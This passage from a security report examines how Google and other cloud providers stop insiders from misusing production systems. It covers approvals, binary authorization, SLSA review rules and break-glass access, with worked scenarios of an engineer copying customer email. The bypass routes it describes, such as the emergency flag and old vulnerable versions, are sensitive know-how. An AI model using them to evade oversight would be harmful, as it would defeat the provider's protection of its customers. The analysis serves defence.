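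An engineer who approves the same restart every week will probably stop reviewing it carefully. That is a good reason to automate routine work before requiring approvals for the rest, as Beekley and Bird's team at Google did. Approvers then see fewer requests, and those requests are more likely to need careful review.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a research review, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before seeing the first nurse's check. Similarly, a cloud provider could have the approver read the customer's ticket, look at the mailbox, and work out what repair it needs before opening the SRE's command. Saltzer and Schroeder's buddy system would go further by requiring the second person to enter the change themselves. Either method would take much longer than clicking a button, so a provider would probably want to reserve it for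 its most dangerous commands.

The comparison with nurses is limited because they are looking for honest mistakes. A dishonest engineer writes the explanation that the approver reads, so priming may be an even bigger problem in cloud operations. But a provider does not have to rely on the approver alone. A proxy can block a command until somebody approves it, and software can check the ticket against the target.

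Two people may also not be independent because they share a goal. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns that organizations with carefully screened staff tend to assume that disloyalty is a problem elsewhere. It gives the example of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, who ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists in 1984. Her security unit kept its Sikh bodyguards despite the risk that some now had a grievance against her, and two of them killed her that October. The presence of a second guard did not protect her because he was part of the plot.

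A provider could choose approvers from a distant part of the company, who are less likely to be friends with the requester or hold a grudge, but they would also know less about the service. Barrett and colleagues describe the same difficulty in choosing someone to audit logs. A teammate knows what an action does and why someone might need it, but may be a close friend of the person who took it. Even an outside auditor may hold back in the hope of being hired again. On Beekley and Bird's team, the approver is usually a teammate, so the team seems to have put knowledge of the service first.

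### Understanding

Czapiński and Wolafka defended MPA by comparing it with code review. They argued that Google already required engineers to review each other's code, so it made sense to require review of production changes too. The comparison is fair, but it makes MPA look less reliable than they probably intended, because code reviewers miss a lot.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations. The researchers planted a security flaw in the code but did not tell participants that the study was about security. For 80 participants, the flaw was SQL injection, a well-known mistake that lets an attacker enter database commands in an ordinary input field. For the other 66, the code wrongly accepted a negative number, to the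 user's advantage.

Of the 80 participants with the textbook flaw, the SQL injection, 52 found it (65%). Only 14 of the 66 with the less familiar flaw, the negative number, found it (21%). The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the negative number. The remaining 60 missed their flaw both times.

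*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a second experiment, which tested whether instructions would help. The researchers divided 150 participants into four groups and had them review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code contained two flaws: an error message that wrote sensitive information to a log, and an obsolete algorithm for protecting passwords.

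| Instructions | Participants | Found the leaking error message | Found the obsolete algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| Review it for security issues | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| The same, with a 22-item security checklist | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 | 28 |

Asking people to look for security issues raised the share who found the obsolete algorithm from 21% to 61%, and the share who found the leak from 3% to 46%. About half still missed the leak. The checklists added no significant improvement, even the one the researchers had written for this code.

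Experience may not solve the problem. In an earlier experiment, 30 hired developers looked for security flaws in a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers did not necessarily find more. In the 2021 experiment, though, people who reviewed code more often and who thought about vulnerabilities while writing code did better.

In some respects, these experiments make approvers look worse than they are. An approver at Google may have a single command to read instead of 160 lines, and usually knows the service. The participants reviewed unfamiliar code for researchers who offered a $5 donation to charity, so they had less at stake than an engineer whose name will be on the approval.

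In other respects, the experiments were easier than real approval work. Nobody had disguised the planted flaws, whereas an insider would try to make a harmful command look ordinary. Every participant also had a flaw to find, but an engineer might approve requests for years without seeing a malicious one, and it must be hard to stay alert for something so rare. The results probably apply more to approvals of long scripts and configuration changes than to approvals of a command like `borg kill`.

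The 2022 experiment suggests one easy improvement. An approval page could include a direct question, such as whether the command could expose or destroy customer data, instead of only a request for approval. The effect might wear off when approvers see the same question every day, which the experiment didn't test because each participant did only one review.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

The hardest test of whether the second person understands the work is an arrangement that Microsoft used for about a decade to maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. ProPublica described it in July 2025 in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*. The department's restrictions on who can handle its sensitive data ruled out many of Microsoft's engineers abroad, including those in China, so Microsoft hired "digital escorts", people in the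 United States with security clearances, to act for the engineers.

A foreign engineer opened a ticket describing the work. An escort with a clearance picked up the ticket and joined the engineer on a video call. The engineer had no direct access to the government's cloud, so he or she sent the commands to the escort, who could read each command and entered it.

This is stricter on paper than approving a broad role, but according to ProPublica, many escorts lacked the technical skill to judge what they were entering. Some were former military personnel with little coding experience, and some earned little more than minimum wage. One escort told ProPublica that they were trusting the engineers not to do anything malicious and could not really tell. A former Microsoft engineer said that if a script called `fix_servers.sh` did something harmful, the escort would have no idea.

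The escorts were reasonably independent of the engineers and may well have been free to refuse a command, but neither helps someone who cannot tell a good command from a bad one. An escort could have stopped an obviously outrageous request, and having a witness may have deterred some people. ProPublica did not identify an attack carried out through the program, but this offers little reassurance because the escorts were the people best placed to notice one.

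Microsoft replied that the arrangement complied with the government's requirements and that its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems. It said escorts received training on protecting sensitive data and on the specific commands they would use. It also pointed to Lockbox, an internal process for reviewing requests.

Three days after the report appeared, Microsoft announced that engineering teams based in China would no longer provide technical assistance for the Defense Department's cloud services. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said that no engineers from any foreign country should maintain or access the department's systems. In August he announced that the department had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern and would require a third-party audit of the program, including the code that Chinese nationals had submitted.

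Microsoft's first change removed the engineers whom the US government trusted least, but it did not make escorts better at judging commands. An escort with the same training would be just as unable to spot a malicious script from an engineer in Texas, or from an attacker using that engineer's account. To fix this, a provider would need escorts who could do the engineers' work, or tools that limit engineers to commands whose effects an escort can understand.

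### Freedom to refuse

Approvers may understand a request, have doubts about it and approve it anyway. Barrett and colleagues give the examples of a request from a manager, a senior engineer, or someone standing over the approver's desk. They advise companies not to build an approval system until they are sure people can say no, because otherwise it will be of little value.

The rule about live emergencies may add to the pressure on the approver. While a service is down, refusing a request prolongs the outage and annoys everyone trying to fix it, and the approver may have only a minute or two to think. A malicious engineer would be more likely to get approval during an outage.

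Barrett and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to let approvers refer a request to a security or investigations team after approving it, so a junior engineer can approve a manager's command to avoid a confrontation and report it once the manager has gone. The other is to have someone independent audit all approvals of a certain type, or a percentage of them.

Both remedies come after the command has run, so they cannot undo a theft, but they can deter one by making people expect to be caught. How well an audit deters people depends on how many approvals it covers and how often someone misbehaves. Suppose auditors examine a random 10% of approvals and always recognize an improper one. An employee who needs just one improper approval has a 90% chance of escaping the audit. If the employee needs ten, the chance that all of them escape is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Auditing a small sample therefore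 works fairly well against repeated misconduct, such as a team approving everything its manager wants, but poorly against an engineer who needs to copy a database once. A provider worried about a single theft should audit every approval that involves its most sensitive data, as Google does with the rare grants of access to its foundational services.

### Whether a second check can make things worse

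MPA might do harm as well as fail to help. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that hiring more guards, a popular response to the September 11 attacks, could make nuclear facilities less secure for three reasons. Each new guard might be working for the enemy, or might share a weakness with the others, so that one cause defeats them all (common-mode error). Guards may put in less effort because they expect others to do the work (social shirking). And the people in charge may take greater risks because they feel better protected (overcompensation).

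Social shirking seems a real danger for MPA. An engineer may type less carefully because a colleague will check the command, and the colleague may check it only briefly because they trust the engineer. Something similar happened in the 2022 code-review experiment, where one participant who missed the obsolete algorithm had assumed that someone else would do a separate security assessment. Overcompensation could occur if a provider lets engineers request wider powers than before because somebody has to approve the requests.

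Sagan's argument is about what can happen, not how often it will. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation to test the effect of adding guards to a simple security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. But a simulation only works out the consequences of its assumptions, so this is weak evidence about real guards and even weaker evidence about cloud engineers.

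Adding an approver is also different from adding a guard who can open the vault alone and might rob it, because an approver can only agree to other people's requests. Extra staff can even make a two-person rule possible, since a very small team may not have a second qualified person on duty. Sagan's warning applies more directly to the number of approvers. If any one of fifty people can approve a request, a dishonest engineer has fifty people to try and can pick the most careless.

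### A separate device

Google's own account of MPA describes a problem much like Sagan's common-mode error. Barrett and colleagues observe that the requester and the approver in a large organization usually work on the same kind of computer, managed by the same central team. An attacker who can break into one workstation can probably break into others. The attacker could then send a request from one employee's machine and approve it from another's without either employee knowing, so the approver's independence, knowledge and courage would make no difference.

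One traditional defense is to give each engineer two computers, one for email and browsing and the other only for production. Google found this expensive and hard to sustain. People wanted much the same features on both machines, and once managers had moved on to other concerns, there was less reason to maintain the second machines.

Three-factor authorization uses a phone instead. An engineer sends a risky command from a workstation as usual. Before acting on it, the production service requires a cryptographically signed approval from a separate authorization service. That service shows the command on the engineer's phone and signs only if the engineer confirms it there. An attacker who controls the workstation can send a command but cannot confirm it on the phone. The engineer also sees a command they never typed, which gives them a good reason to call the security team.

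The three-factor prompt goes further than the phone prompts that many companies use for logging in, because it comes with each risky command and shows what the command is. A login prompt confirms that the right person is at the keyboard, but malicious software can wait until the login is over and then act.

The phone has to be harder to break into than the workstation, or the attacker will take over both. Google found that its staff accepted tighter restrictions on their phones, such as extra network monitoring, a short list of permitted apps and a limited number of reachable sites, than on their computers. It also saved some work by reusing the system that sends login alerts to its users' Android phones.

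For the riskiest operations, Barrett and colleagues suggest combining the two controls, so that the requester confirms on their phone and a colleague approves through an ordinary web page. An outside attacker who controls both workstations can fake the colleague's approval but still needs the requester's phone, while a dishonest requester, who has the phone, still needs the colleague to approve.

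The combination leaves one gap. A dishonest engineer who has also broken into a colleague's workstation can confirm the request on their own phone and then approve it from the colleague's machine. Barrett and colleagues seem to allow for this when they say the combination defends against most of these threats. A provider could close the gap by making the approver confirm on a secured phone as well, though every approval would then take a few seconds longer.

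## Binary Authorization for Borg: controlling which code may run

Approvals and safe proxies limit what engineers do by hand, but an engineer who can't open a customer's mailbox could still deploy a program that copies the messages. Czapiński and Wolafka wrote in 2019 that SREs could run any program with any configuration.

Before Borg starts a job, Google's Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) checks the job's binary and configuration against the policy of the service identity under which the job will run. A binary is a program in the form that a computer runs, as opposed to the source code that people write. BAB lets Google trust a specific piece of reviewed code instead of everyone who can use an identity.

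### How source code becomes a running job

Google makes four steps mandatory by default: code review, a verifiable build, deployment in a container, and a service identity.

Google keeps most of its source code in a single repository, so it can enforce review in one place. A second engineer reviews each change, and the owners of the affected system must approve it. In *Deploying Code*, a chapter of Google's 2020 book, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues class code review as a form of multi-party authorization. It has the same weaknesses as other forms, since reviewers overlook flaws and two engineers can collude to bypass it.

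A central build system then turns the source code into a binary, in a locked-down environment separate from the employees who request builds. It also produces provenance, a signed record of the source code, dependencies and build settings, with a hash of each output file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so if anyone alters the binary later, its hash no longer matches the record. Spradlin and colleagues call a build verifiable if its provenance is trustworthy.

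The binary then goes to Borg in a container image. Google's teams normally replace a deployed container with a complete new build rather than edit it, so changes to a service's code go through the same checks each time.

Finally, Borg gives the job the certificate that proves its service identity. BAB is effective because it controls whether a job gets this certificate. A program without the certificate cannot use the email service's permissions.

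### Making provenance trustworthy

BAB is only as reliable as the provenance it checks, and a build system is hard to protect because it has to run other people's code, often including engineers' own scripts. Spradlin and colleagues warn that a malicious script could steal the key that signs provenance, insert false information into the record, or interfere with another team's build.

Their remedy splits the build system in two. A trusted program called an orchestrator prepares a clean environment, starts the build, and signs the provenance at the end. The engineer's scripts run in a separate environment without access to the signing key.

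Reviewed source code can still produce a malicious binary if someone tampers with the build tools. GCC, a compiler that turns source code into a binary, has an option that lets a user redefine names in the code and completely change what the program does. A compiler with a backdoor could do the same without any special option. Spradlin and colleagues therefore recommend hermetic builds, in which engineers declare every input in advance, including the compiler, and other engineers review that choice like any other code.

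Another way to check a binary is to build it again and see whether the result is identical. But builds can take minutes or hours, while a deployment system may have milliseconds to decide. Many builds also don't give exactly the same output twice. Debian, an open-source operating system project, uses independent rebuilders to make this check. Google relies on its own build service instead of rebuilding binaries.

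This makes the build service a valuable target. According to SLSA, a public specification that grew out of BAB, the SolarWinds attackers compromised the company's build platform and inserted malicious behavior during each build. An attacker who compromised Google's build service in the same way could presumably get valid provenance for a malicious binary, and BAB would accept it. Google says it protects the systems that enforce BAB with strict automated requirements and additional manual controls, but it doesn't describe them.

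### A policy for each service

Every service on Borg must have a BAB policy, which its owners write when they set the service up. The policy defines what code and configuration may run under the service's identity. Changing the policy is a code change that needs review, so an engineer cannot loosen it alone to run something it would have blocked.

Google attaches policies to identities because the same program can run in several places with access to different data. A harmless test copy and a live copy that reads customers' mail may need very different rules. By default, a policy has three requirements:

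- **Auditable code.** Provenance must connect the container image to human-readable source code. Google keeps that source for at least 18 months, even if the engineer never submitted it to the main repository.
- **Submitted code.** The build must use code from a specified place in Google's repository. Google says submission "generally implies" that someone reviewed the code, which leaves room for exceptions.
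- **Submitted configuration.** Settings must go through the same review and submission process as code, including any options that an engineer would otherwise type when starting the job.

The configuration rule matters because a legitimate program with the wrong settings can do as much harm as a malicious one. If the email service had a setting for where to send backup copies, an engineer could point it at their own storage without changing any code. Spradlin and colleagues observe that engineers who would never deploy a private build may readily deploy an unreviewed setting. They also concede that a company can't treat every kind of configuration as code.

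To test a binary against a policy, the checker first verifies the signature on the provenance, then confirms that the hash in the provenance matches the binary, and finally compares the details in the provenance with the policy's rules. For example, if a policy accepts only code from one repository, the repository named in the provenance has to match exactly.

Google originally kept provenance in a database and looked it up by file hash. Many builds produce identical files, so one hash could match many records, and the empty file alone had millions. To check such a file, the system had to search its records for one that satisfied the policy, which could take far longer than the target of 100 milliseconds. If the search failed, the engineer learned only that none of several hundred thousand records had passed. Spradlin and colleagues now recommend sending the provenance along with the binary.

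### Checks before and after a job starts

Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, issues the certificates that jobs need. When an engineer submits a job, Borg Prime consults BAB before granting a certificate and starts the job only if it satisfies the policy. This check, which Google calls deploy-time enforcement, applies even if the engineer is authorized to deploy jobs under the job's identity.

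The check has to happen at a point that no deployment can avoid. In a similar system that Spradlin and colleagues describe, each machine accepts work only from the central controller, so engineers cannot bypass it by sending jobs directly to a machine.

BAB also rechecks jobs at least once a day, a process Google calls continuous verification. A job may violate policy because its owners adopted a stricter one after it started, or because an engineer started it with BAB's emergency override. If BAB finds a violation, it notifies the service's owners so they can deal with it, but Google doesn't say that BAB stops the job.

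In rare cases, a service's owners can opt out of deploy-time enforcement if they have a good enough reason, leaving only the later checks. Lees and Chuvakin write that Google began with monitoring, which let it find problems without disrupting production. But its operations team spent more time fixing problems than preventing them. For new projects, Google now typically monitors only briefly to test the rules before enforcing them.

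Google also had to persuade its product teams to adopt BAB. Before making anything mandatory, it recruited a few volunteers among service owners who would benefit early. One attraction was that BAB could automate manual checks, such as those that US law requires for financial reporting systems.

### An unreviewed program that copies email

Suppose an SRE on the email team makes a private copy of the service's code and adds a few lines that send certain messages to storage the SRE controls. The SRE skips code review and has the central build system build the copy. Google evidently allows such builds, since it keeps the source code for them. The build's provenance is genuine and shows that the code did not come from the approved place. The SRE then tries to run the program under the email service's identity.

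With deploy-time enforcement and the default policy, the attempt fails because the code breaks the submission rule, even though the signature is valid and the hash matches. Borg Prime does not issue a certificate, and the job does not start.

The SRE might try to get around the refusal. Editing the provenance would invalidate its signature, and attaching the real email service's provenance would fail because the hash would not match. The SRE could run the real email program with different settings, but those need review too. The malicious program might run under a test identity, but that identity would have no permission to read customers' mail. Apart from the emergency override, the SRE's best option may be to submit the malicious lines and hope the reviewer misses them.

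If the service instead relies on continuous verification alone, the job starts, gets its certificate and begins copying messages. BAB might not discover the violation for a day. At a hypothetical 100 megabytes per second, the job could copy about 8.6 terabytes in that time. BAB would then notify the service's owners, who may well include the SRE. The SRE's colleagues could stop the job and start an investigation, but they couldn't recover the copied messages.

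Under a policy that requires only auditable code, BAB would allow the job and report no violation. Because the central build system made the binary, investigators could later find its exact source code, but they would look only if something else made them suspicious. If the policy turned BAB off, the SRE could run a program built on a laptop, and investigators might have no record of its source code.

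The email service should have neither of these policies. Google requires BAB protection for identities that can reach user data or other sensitive information. It allows permissive policies only for services without such access and for rare, approved exceptions. The protection therefore depends on Google knowing which services can reach sensitive data and being strict about exceptions.

### Code that gets less review

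In May 2024, Google wrote that BAB applies to all services on Borg. A month later, it wrote that the majority of its production workloads run code and configurations built from peer-reviewed sources, which it enforces through BAB. The statements are compatible because every service needs a policy, but some policies require very little. "Majority" could mean anything from 51% to 99%, though Google says it includes the foundational services.

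Open-source software is another weak point. When Google's engineers import a new version of an outside project, they check that the change is appropriate, for example that it is the latest version. But Google often lacks the same review controls for every change made by the project's own developers. An insider who also contributed to such a project could plant a flaw there and wait for Google to import it. The flawed code could pass BAB's checks because BAB would correctly trace it to Google's repository.

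Provenance helps with some attacks on outside software. In an attack on the event-stream package, someone published a malicious binary of a component without making a matching change to its source code. Provenance would have exposed the difference, but it would not help if the malicious lines were in the source code itself.

Google says human review before deployment does not suit the iterative development of machine-learning code or high-frequency data analysis. It uses other controls to compensate but doesn't say what they are, so outsiders cannot judge how well they replace review by a second person.

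*Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) explains why training an AI model is less orderly than building ordinary software. Engineers often train a model through a series of improvised steps across several systems and don't record them all in one place. Specialized hardware makes the work harder to isolate. Training data may be too large and change too often for people to review.

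Because training is expensive, many tools also let engineers add new data or code to a job that is already running. BAB checks what goes into a job at the start, so code added later could bypass that check unless Google controls it some other way.

Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in April 2024 that Google was starting to sign provenance records for its models. Each record ties a model to the service account that trained it, so that an insider cannot change the model's weights without detection. A thief could still copy the weights, because copying does not change them.

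### Stopping a job or restoring an old one

BAB doesn't prevent the two actions that Czapiński and Wolafka warned about: shutting down a job and restoring an old version with a known flaw. It controls only what may run, so Google needs safe proxies and safety checks to guard against shutdowns.

None of BAB's three default requirements concerns a program's age, so they don't prevent someone from running an old version with a security flaw. Suppose an earlier version of the email service failed to check whether a user owned the mailbox they asked for. Without running any unreviewed code, an SRE could restore that version, log in as an ordinary user and read somebody else's mail.

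Service owners can add rules against this. Spradlin and colleagues suggest accepting only recent versions, or only code that has passed a vulnerability scan within a set number of days. Joyner and colleagues describe a deny list of bad versions that the deployment system refuses to run.

Any such rule limits how engineers can respond to an outage, because going back to an earlier version is often the quickest way to end one. Banning all old versions would remove that option, but allowing them all would let an attacker exploit any past vulnerability. A deny list of versions with known flaws seems a reasonable compromise, since engineers can still return to the others. But somebody has to notice each flaw and add the affected versions to the list, and until then the SRE can use them.

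### Workload security rings

Some jobs will always run without BAB, because reviewing every change would slow down early development and experiments too much. *Workload Security Rings* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2023) gives fine-tuning machine-learning models as an example. Such a job may have no permission to read anything sensitive, but it could share a machine with a job that has that permission.

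By default, Borg separates the jobs on a machine with the operating system's boundaries, which are weaker than those between virtual machines. An engineer could run an unreviewed experiment that exploits a flaw in the operating system, takes over the machine and hijacks the email job running there. The email job has already passed BAB's checks and received its certificate, so the engineer could use that job's permissions without deploying anything under its identity.

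Google addresses this by keeping the two jobs on different machines. It sorts jobs into four classes, called workload security rings, and divides its machines into three kinds of pool.

| Ring | Jobs in it | Machines they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Services whose compromise could affect all of Google's products, such as identity management | Foundational |
| Sensitive | Jobs that can reach user or customer data, or could cause widespread outages | Production |
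| Hardened | Less critical supporting jobs that use BAB or run in a sandbox | Production or development |
| Unhardened | All other jobs, including those that run untrusted code | Development |

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits the damage a program can do. Some jobs need one even if they use BAB, because reviewed code can have bugs. For example, a program that encodes videos has to process files from strangers, and an attacker might use one of those files to exploit a bug and take over the program. Sandboxes can reduce efficiency by a double-digit percentage, so Google would not want to put every job in one.

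Separate pools also waste capacity, since one may be full while another has idle machines. Hardened jobs reduce the waste by using spare capacity in both the production and development pools. Google forbids hardened jobs to create new jobs. Otherwise, an unhardened job on a development machine could take over a hardened neighbor and use it to start a job on a production machine.

An attacker can still spread from one job to another on the development machines. The separation may also weaken in an emergency. Czapiński and Wolafka say that reliability and security engineers may temporarily lift the restrictions to prevent an outage if a surge in demand fills a pool.

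### Code signing and the product called Binary Authorization

BAB differs from code signing, in which a company signs a program with a secret key and computers refuse to run it without a valid signature. A plain signature proves that someone with the key approved the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show what source code went into the file or whether anyone reviewed it.

BAB also uses signatures, but the signature protects a detailed record, called provenance, that can be checked against each service's own policy. Suppose a company wants each service to run only code from that service's own repository. With plain code signing, it needs a separate key for each repository and has to trust the build system to pick the right one. If the build system signs provenance instead, it can use one key for everything, and each service's policy names the repository it accepts.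 Spradlin and colleagues prefer this because the company can see each service's rules in one place.

Google also sells a product called Binary Authorization. Lees and Chuvakin use that name for both the product and Google's internal practice. The product checks container images before they run on services such as Google Kubernetes Engine, which manages containers. The customer decides which checks an image must pass, such as a vulnerability scan and a quality review. The system or person responsible for each check signs an attestation, a statement that the image passed.

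The Binary Authorization product restricts what a customer's engineers can deploy, while Google uses BAB to restrict its own engineers. A bank that turns on the product can stop its staff from deploying an unapproved program, but this gives it no extra protection from an SRE at Google.

### SLSA and its rule on two-person review

In 2021 Google turned the ideas behind BAB into a public specification, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), and soon donated it to the Open Source Security Foundation. Organizations can use SLSA to describe how well they protect their software and to improve that protection one level at a time.

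SLSA (2025) announced the current version, 1.2, in November of that year. Earlier versions concentrated on how organizations build software, and this one adds a Source track for how they write, review and manage the code. The track's first level requires version control, and the second adds a reliable history with provenance for each revision. Level 3 requires the organization to continuously enforce its own technical rules.

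Level 4 of SLSA's *Source* track requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the version of the code that an organization releases. A trusted author counts as one of the two, but a change by anyone else needs two trusted reviewers. Google's ordinary rule, that someone other than the author must approve a change, looks much the same.

The specification also requires approval to cover the final revision, so an author cannot get approval for a harmless change and then add a malicious line. Approval for one branch doesn't automatically carry over to another, and reviewers must see clearly what accepting the change would do. The specification says reviewers "should" consider at least the security-relevant properties of the code, but doesn't require it.

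SLSA cites the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap as a case where a second reviewer might have helped. A contractor with access to the exchange's code repository redirected cryptocurrency to themselves by adding malicious code.

Level 4 lets an organization permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-person review, provided that no one person can alter the robot's code or identity. SLSA's examples include Dependabot, which updates a project's dependencies, and programs that move code between repositories. The specification defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI system that reviews code cannot count as one of the two people. An organization might still try to exempt an AI system that writes code as a trusted robot.

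SLSA rates a program separately from its dependencies, the outside software it uses, so a high level on the Source track doesn't cover them. SLSA has a draft Dependency track and a draft track for detecting tampering with the computers that perform builds.

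## Break-glass access: the exceptions to the rules

Break-glass access lets people bypass some or all of the normal controls in an emergency. The company logs its use and reviews it afterwards. Barrett and colleagues trace the name to fire alarms labeled "break glass in case of emergency". Anyone can set one off without permission, but the broken glass makes it obvious that somebody did.

Break-glass access comes last on Beekley and Bird's list of methods, after tools and individually approved commands. It lets engineers act without the usual checks in an emergency, but only on systems they ought to have access to, such as the services they normally look after.

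### Other kinds of exception

Engineers may use both break-glass access and temporary access-on-demand grants during an incident, so the two are easy to confuse. A temporary grant goes through the normal controls, and a colleague has to approve it.

A standing policy exception, such as a policy that turns BAB off for a service, is approved in advance and applies every day, not just in emergencies. It can be riskier than break-glass access, because an engineer who runs unreviewed code under it breaks no rule and sets off no alert.

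Recovery from a lockout is the most extreme kind of break-glass access. In a lockout, a failure shuts a company's staff out of the systems they need to repair, including those that normally grant access.

### Why the controls need a way around them

The controls are programs that run in production, so they can fail too. Suppose a faulty update makes the approval service reject every request. Its engineers can't restore the previous version, because the command to do so needs the service's approval. A broken BAB could similarly block the deployment of its own fix. Google gives this risk as one reason for BAB's emergency override. The other is that engineers may need to run unreviewed code to end an outage.

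Access policies can also go wrong when the software works correctly. Barrett and colleagues give the example of a bad update that makes the authorization system refuse many legitimate requests. Beekley compared having no emergency route to locking the keys in the car. The risk is small, but one outage can take down several services at once, including the tools engineers would use to fix it.

### Google's emergency routes compared

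Google has different emergency routes for different failures. In 2019, Czapiński and Wolafka proposed the fallbacks for when the approval service or proxy fails, and Google may have changed them since. Google described the other routes in 2024.

| Route | Who can use it | Does a second person have to approve? | What goes into the log | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAB's emergency flag | A developer deploying a job | Google doesn't mention approval | Details of the job, a reference to a snapshot of its code, and the justification | The central security team and the team that owns the service identity |
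| One-person request when the approval service is down | An engineer who would normally need approval | No | The request's justification | Probably security staff, who should review it |
| Proxy's break-glass mode when a service it relies on is down | Users of the proxy, once its SREs switch the mode on | The proxy's SREs must agree to switch it on | The proxy's usual audit log, which it may store locally | Unspecified, apart from the proxy's SREs |
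| Temporary role membership when the proxy is down | Eligible members of the role | Yes, under access on demand | The request and the actions during the grant | Google's monitoring staff, and a security team for foundational services |
| Emergency SSH access | SREs | Yes | A complete transcript of the session | Unspecified |
| Offline SSH keys for a lockout | Unspecified | No | A complete transcript of the session | Unspecified |

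BAB's emergency flag lets a program run under a service's identity even if nobody has reviewed its code. Google says "a developer" can use the flag, but only the people responsible for a service can deploy jobs under its identity, so in most cases the developer is probably one of the service's own SREs.

When an approval service breaks, Czapiński and Wolafka's first remedy is to call the SREs who run it, because a quick fix makes a bypass unnecessary. When a service that the proxy relies on fails, engineers can contact that service's SREs or use its own break-glass mechanism. If neither works, the proxy's SREs can relax the proxy's rules, for example by letting it store its audit logs locally. The proxy can then keep working, but anyone who takes over its machine might be able to alter the logs before Google copies them elsewhere.

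If the proxy is down, engineers can request temporary membership in the relevant production groups, which restores the direct access that the proxy replaced.

The lockout keys are SSH keys for use only when Google's staff cannot get in any other way. Google says it creates them through a separate, auditable process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, so someone who breaks into an engineer's workstation won't find them there. But Google describes this access as unilateral, so a person who obtains a key can apparently use it alone. The keys' security therefore depends heavily on who can physically reach the hardware, which Google doesn't explain.

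### Whether an emergency removes the need for approval

Google's publications seem to differ on whether emergency access requires approval. In the 2020 book, Barrett and colleagues write that a break-glass mechanism bypasses the authorization system completely. Google's 2024 document on production services says that even emergency access to foundational services needs another person's approval, except in a lockout.

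The two texts disagree mostly because they have different purposes. Barrett and colleagues are advising other companies on what to build in case their authorization system breaks. If that system also handles approvals, requiring one would block emergency access just when it is needed. The 2024 document describes Google's strictest settings, and its exception for lockouts covers much the same failure. Under both approaches, therefore, one person can act alone when the system that checks permissions has failed.

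In many other emergencies, the approval system still works. For example, a service might crash in a way that no existing tool can fix, while colleagues are available to approve an unusual repair. Barrett and colleagues say that a broad approval, such as one to join a powerful group, can serve as a break-glass mechanism. The engineer bypasses the usual limits on which commands they can run but still needs a colleague's agreement. This is consistent with Google's 2024 rule for foundational services.

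BAB's emergency flag is harder to reconcile with the rule. An engineer who could use the flag alone on Google's identity management service would have unilateral access to a foundational service. Google may disable the flag for such services or require an approval that it hasn't described.

Beekley and Bird's break-glass route also seems to let one person act alone, since their team uses it when the approval system is down. The security services their team runs may not count as foundational, or Google may have tightened its rules between their 2022 talk and the 2024 document. For services without the strictest settings, it seems safest to assume that one engineer can still act alone in some emergencies.

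### What detection is worth against a single theft

When an engineer can act without approval, the remaining controls mostly detect misuse instead of preventing it. BAB would normally stop the SRE in the earlier example from starting a program to copy customers' email, but the SRE could use the emergency flag and invent a justification about an outage.

BAB would then notify the central security team and the email team. Suppose someone reads the notification, realizes the excuse is false and stops the job after 15 minutes. At the 100 megabytes per second assumed earlier, the program would already have copied 90 gigabytes, about 1% of what it could have copied in a day. The alert therefore helps a lot against a large theft, but it does much less to protect a single mailbox, which the program could probably have copied before anyone opened the notification.

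Detection helps more when the provider can make the stolen information useless. If an engineer copies a password or an encryption key, the provider may be able to replace it before anyone uses it, but it can't take back private messages that somebody has already read.

The prospect of getting caught also deters some people more than others. An employee who wants to keep their job has good reason not to use break-glass access out of curiosity. An outside attacker with a stolen account has less to fear, because the log will contain the employee's name. The threat of dismissal will also do little to stop an employee who has already decided to leave.

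A real outage makes misuse harder to detect, because several engineers may use emergency access within an hour, all with plausible reasons. Security staff have to pick out any dishonest request while everyone else is trying to restore the service. An insider who disabled the approval service could also create the emergency that justified bypassing it.

### What investigators can learn from the logs

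An investigator can learn more from some emergency routes than from others. BAB keeps a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code, so an expert can read the code and work out what the program was meant to do. A log entry recording only that an engineer opened a shell is much less useful, because the engineer could have done almost anything next.

Barrett and colleagues' warning about interactive sessions matters most during emergency access, when a knowledgeable insider who can defeat a session log may also have very broad powers. Even a complete transcript can be hard to use. Some programs constantly redraw the screen, so the reviewer has to replay the session to understand it. One connection can also carry several sessions at once, leaving their records mixed together.

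Google doesn't say how it stops an engineer from tampering with the transcript of an emergency session. It records attempts to connect over SSH both on the target machine and at a central proxy. If an engineer erased the machine's record, the proxy would still have evidence of the connection, though not necessarily of what the engineer did. Google calls its automated detection of malicious commands "inherently reactive".

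### Reviews by colleagues and by a central team

At Google, teams usually review their own break-glass events. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a team use its weekly meeting to go through the events from the last on-call shift. Having to explain break-glass use to colleagues gives engineers a reason to use the ordinary tools, and to improve those tools when they are inadequate.

Teammates can also spot misuse that outsiders would miss. If an engineer repeatedly uses emergency access to reach an unusual database, a colleague may know that the engineer's work doesn't involve it. But a weekly meeting is too slow to stop a theft.

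A central team is better placed to find an attacker who moves from one team's systems to another's, because each team might see only one or two odd events that look suspicious only together. The central team can also set tripwires, extra alerts that few people know about, so an insider can't plan around all of them. Barrett and colleagues advise involving the legal and human resources departments to make sure such monitoring is appropriate.

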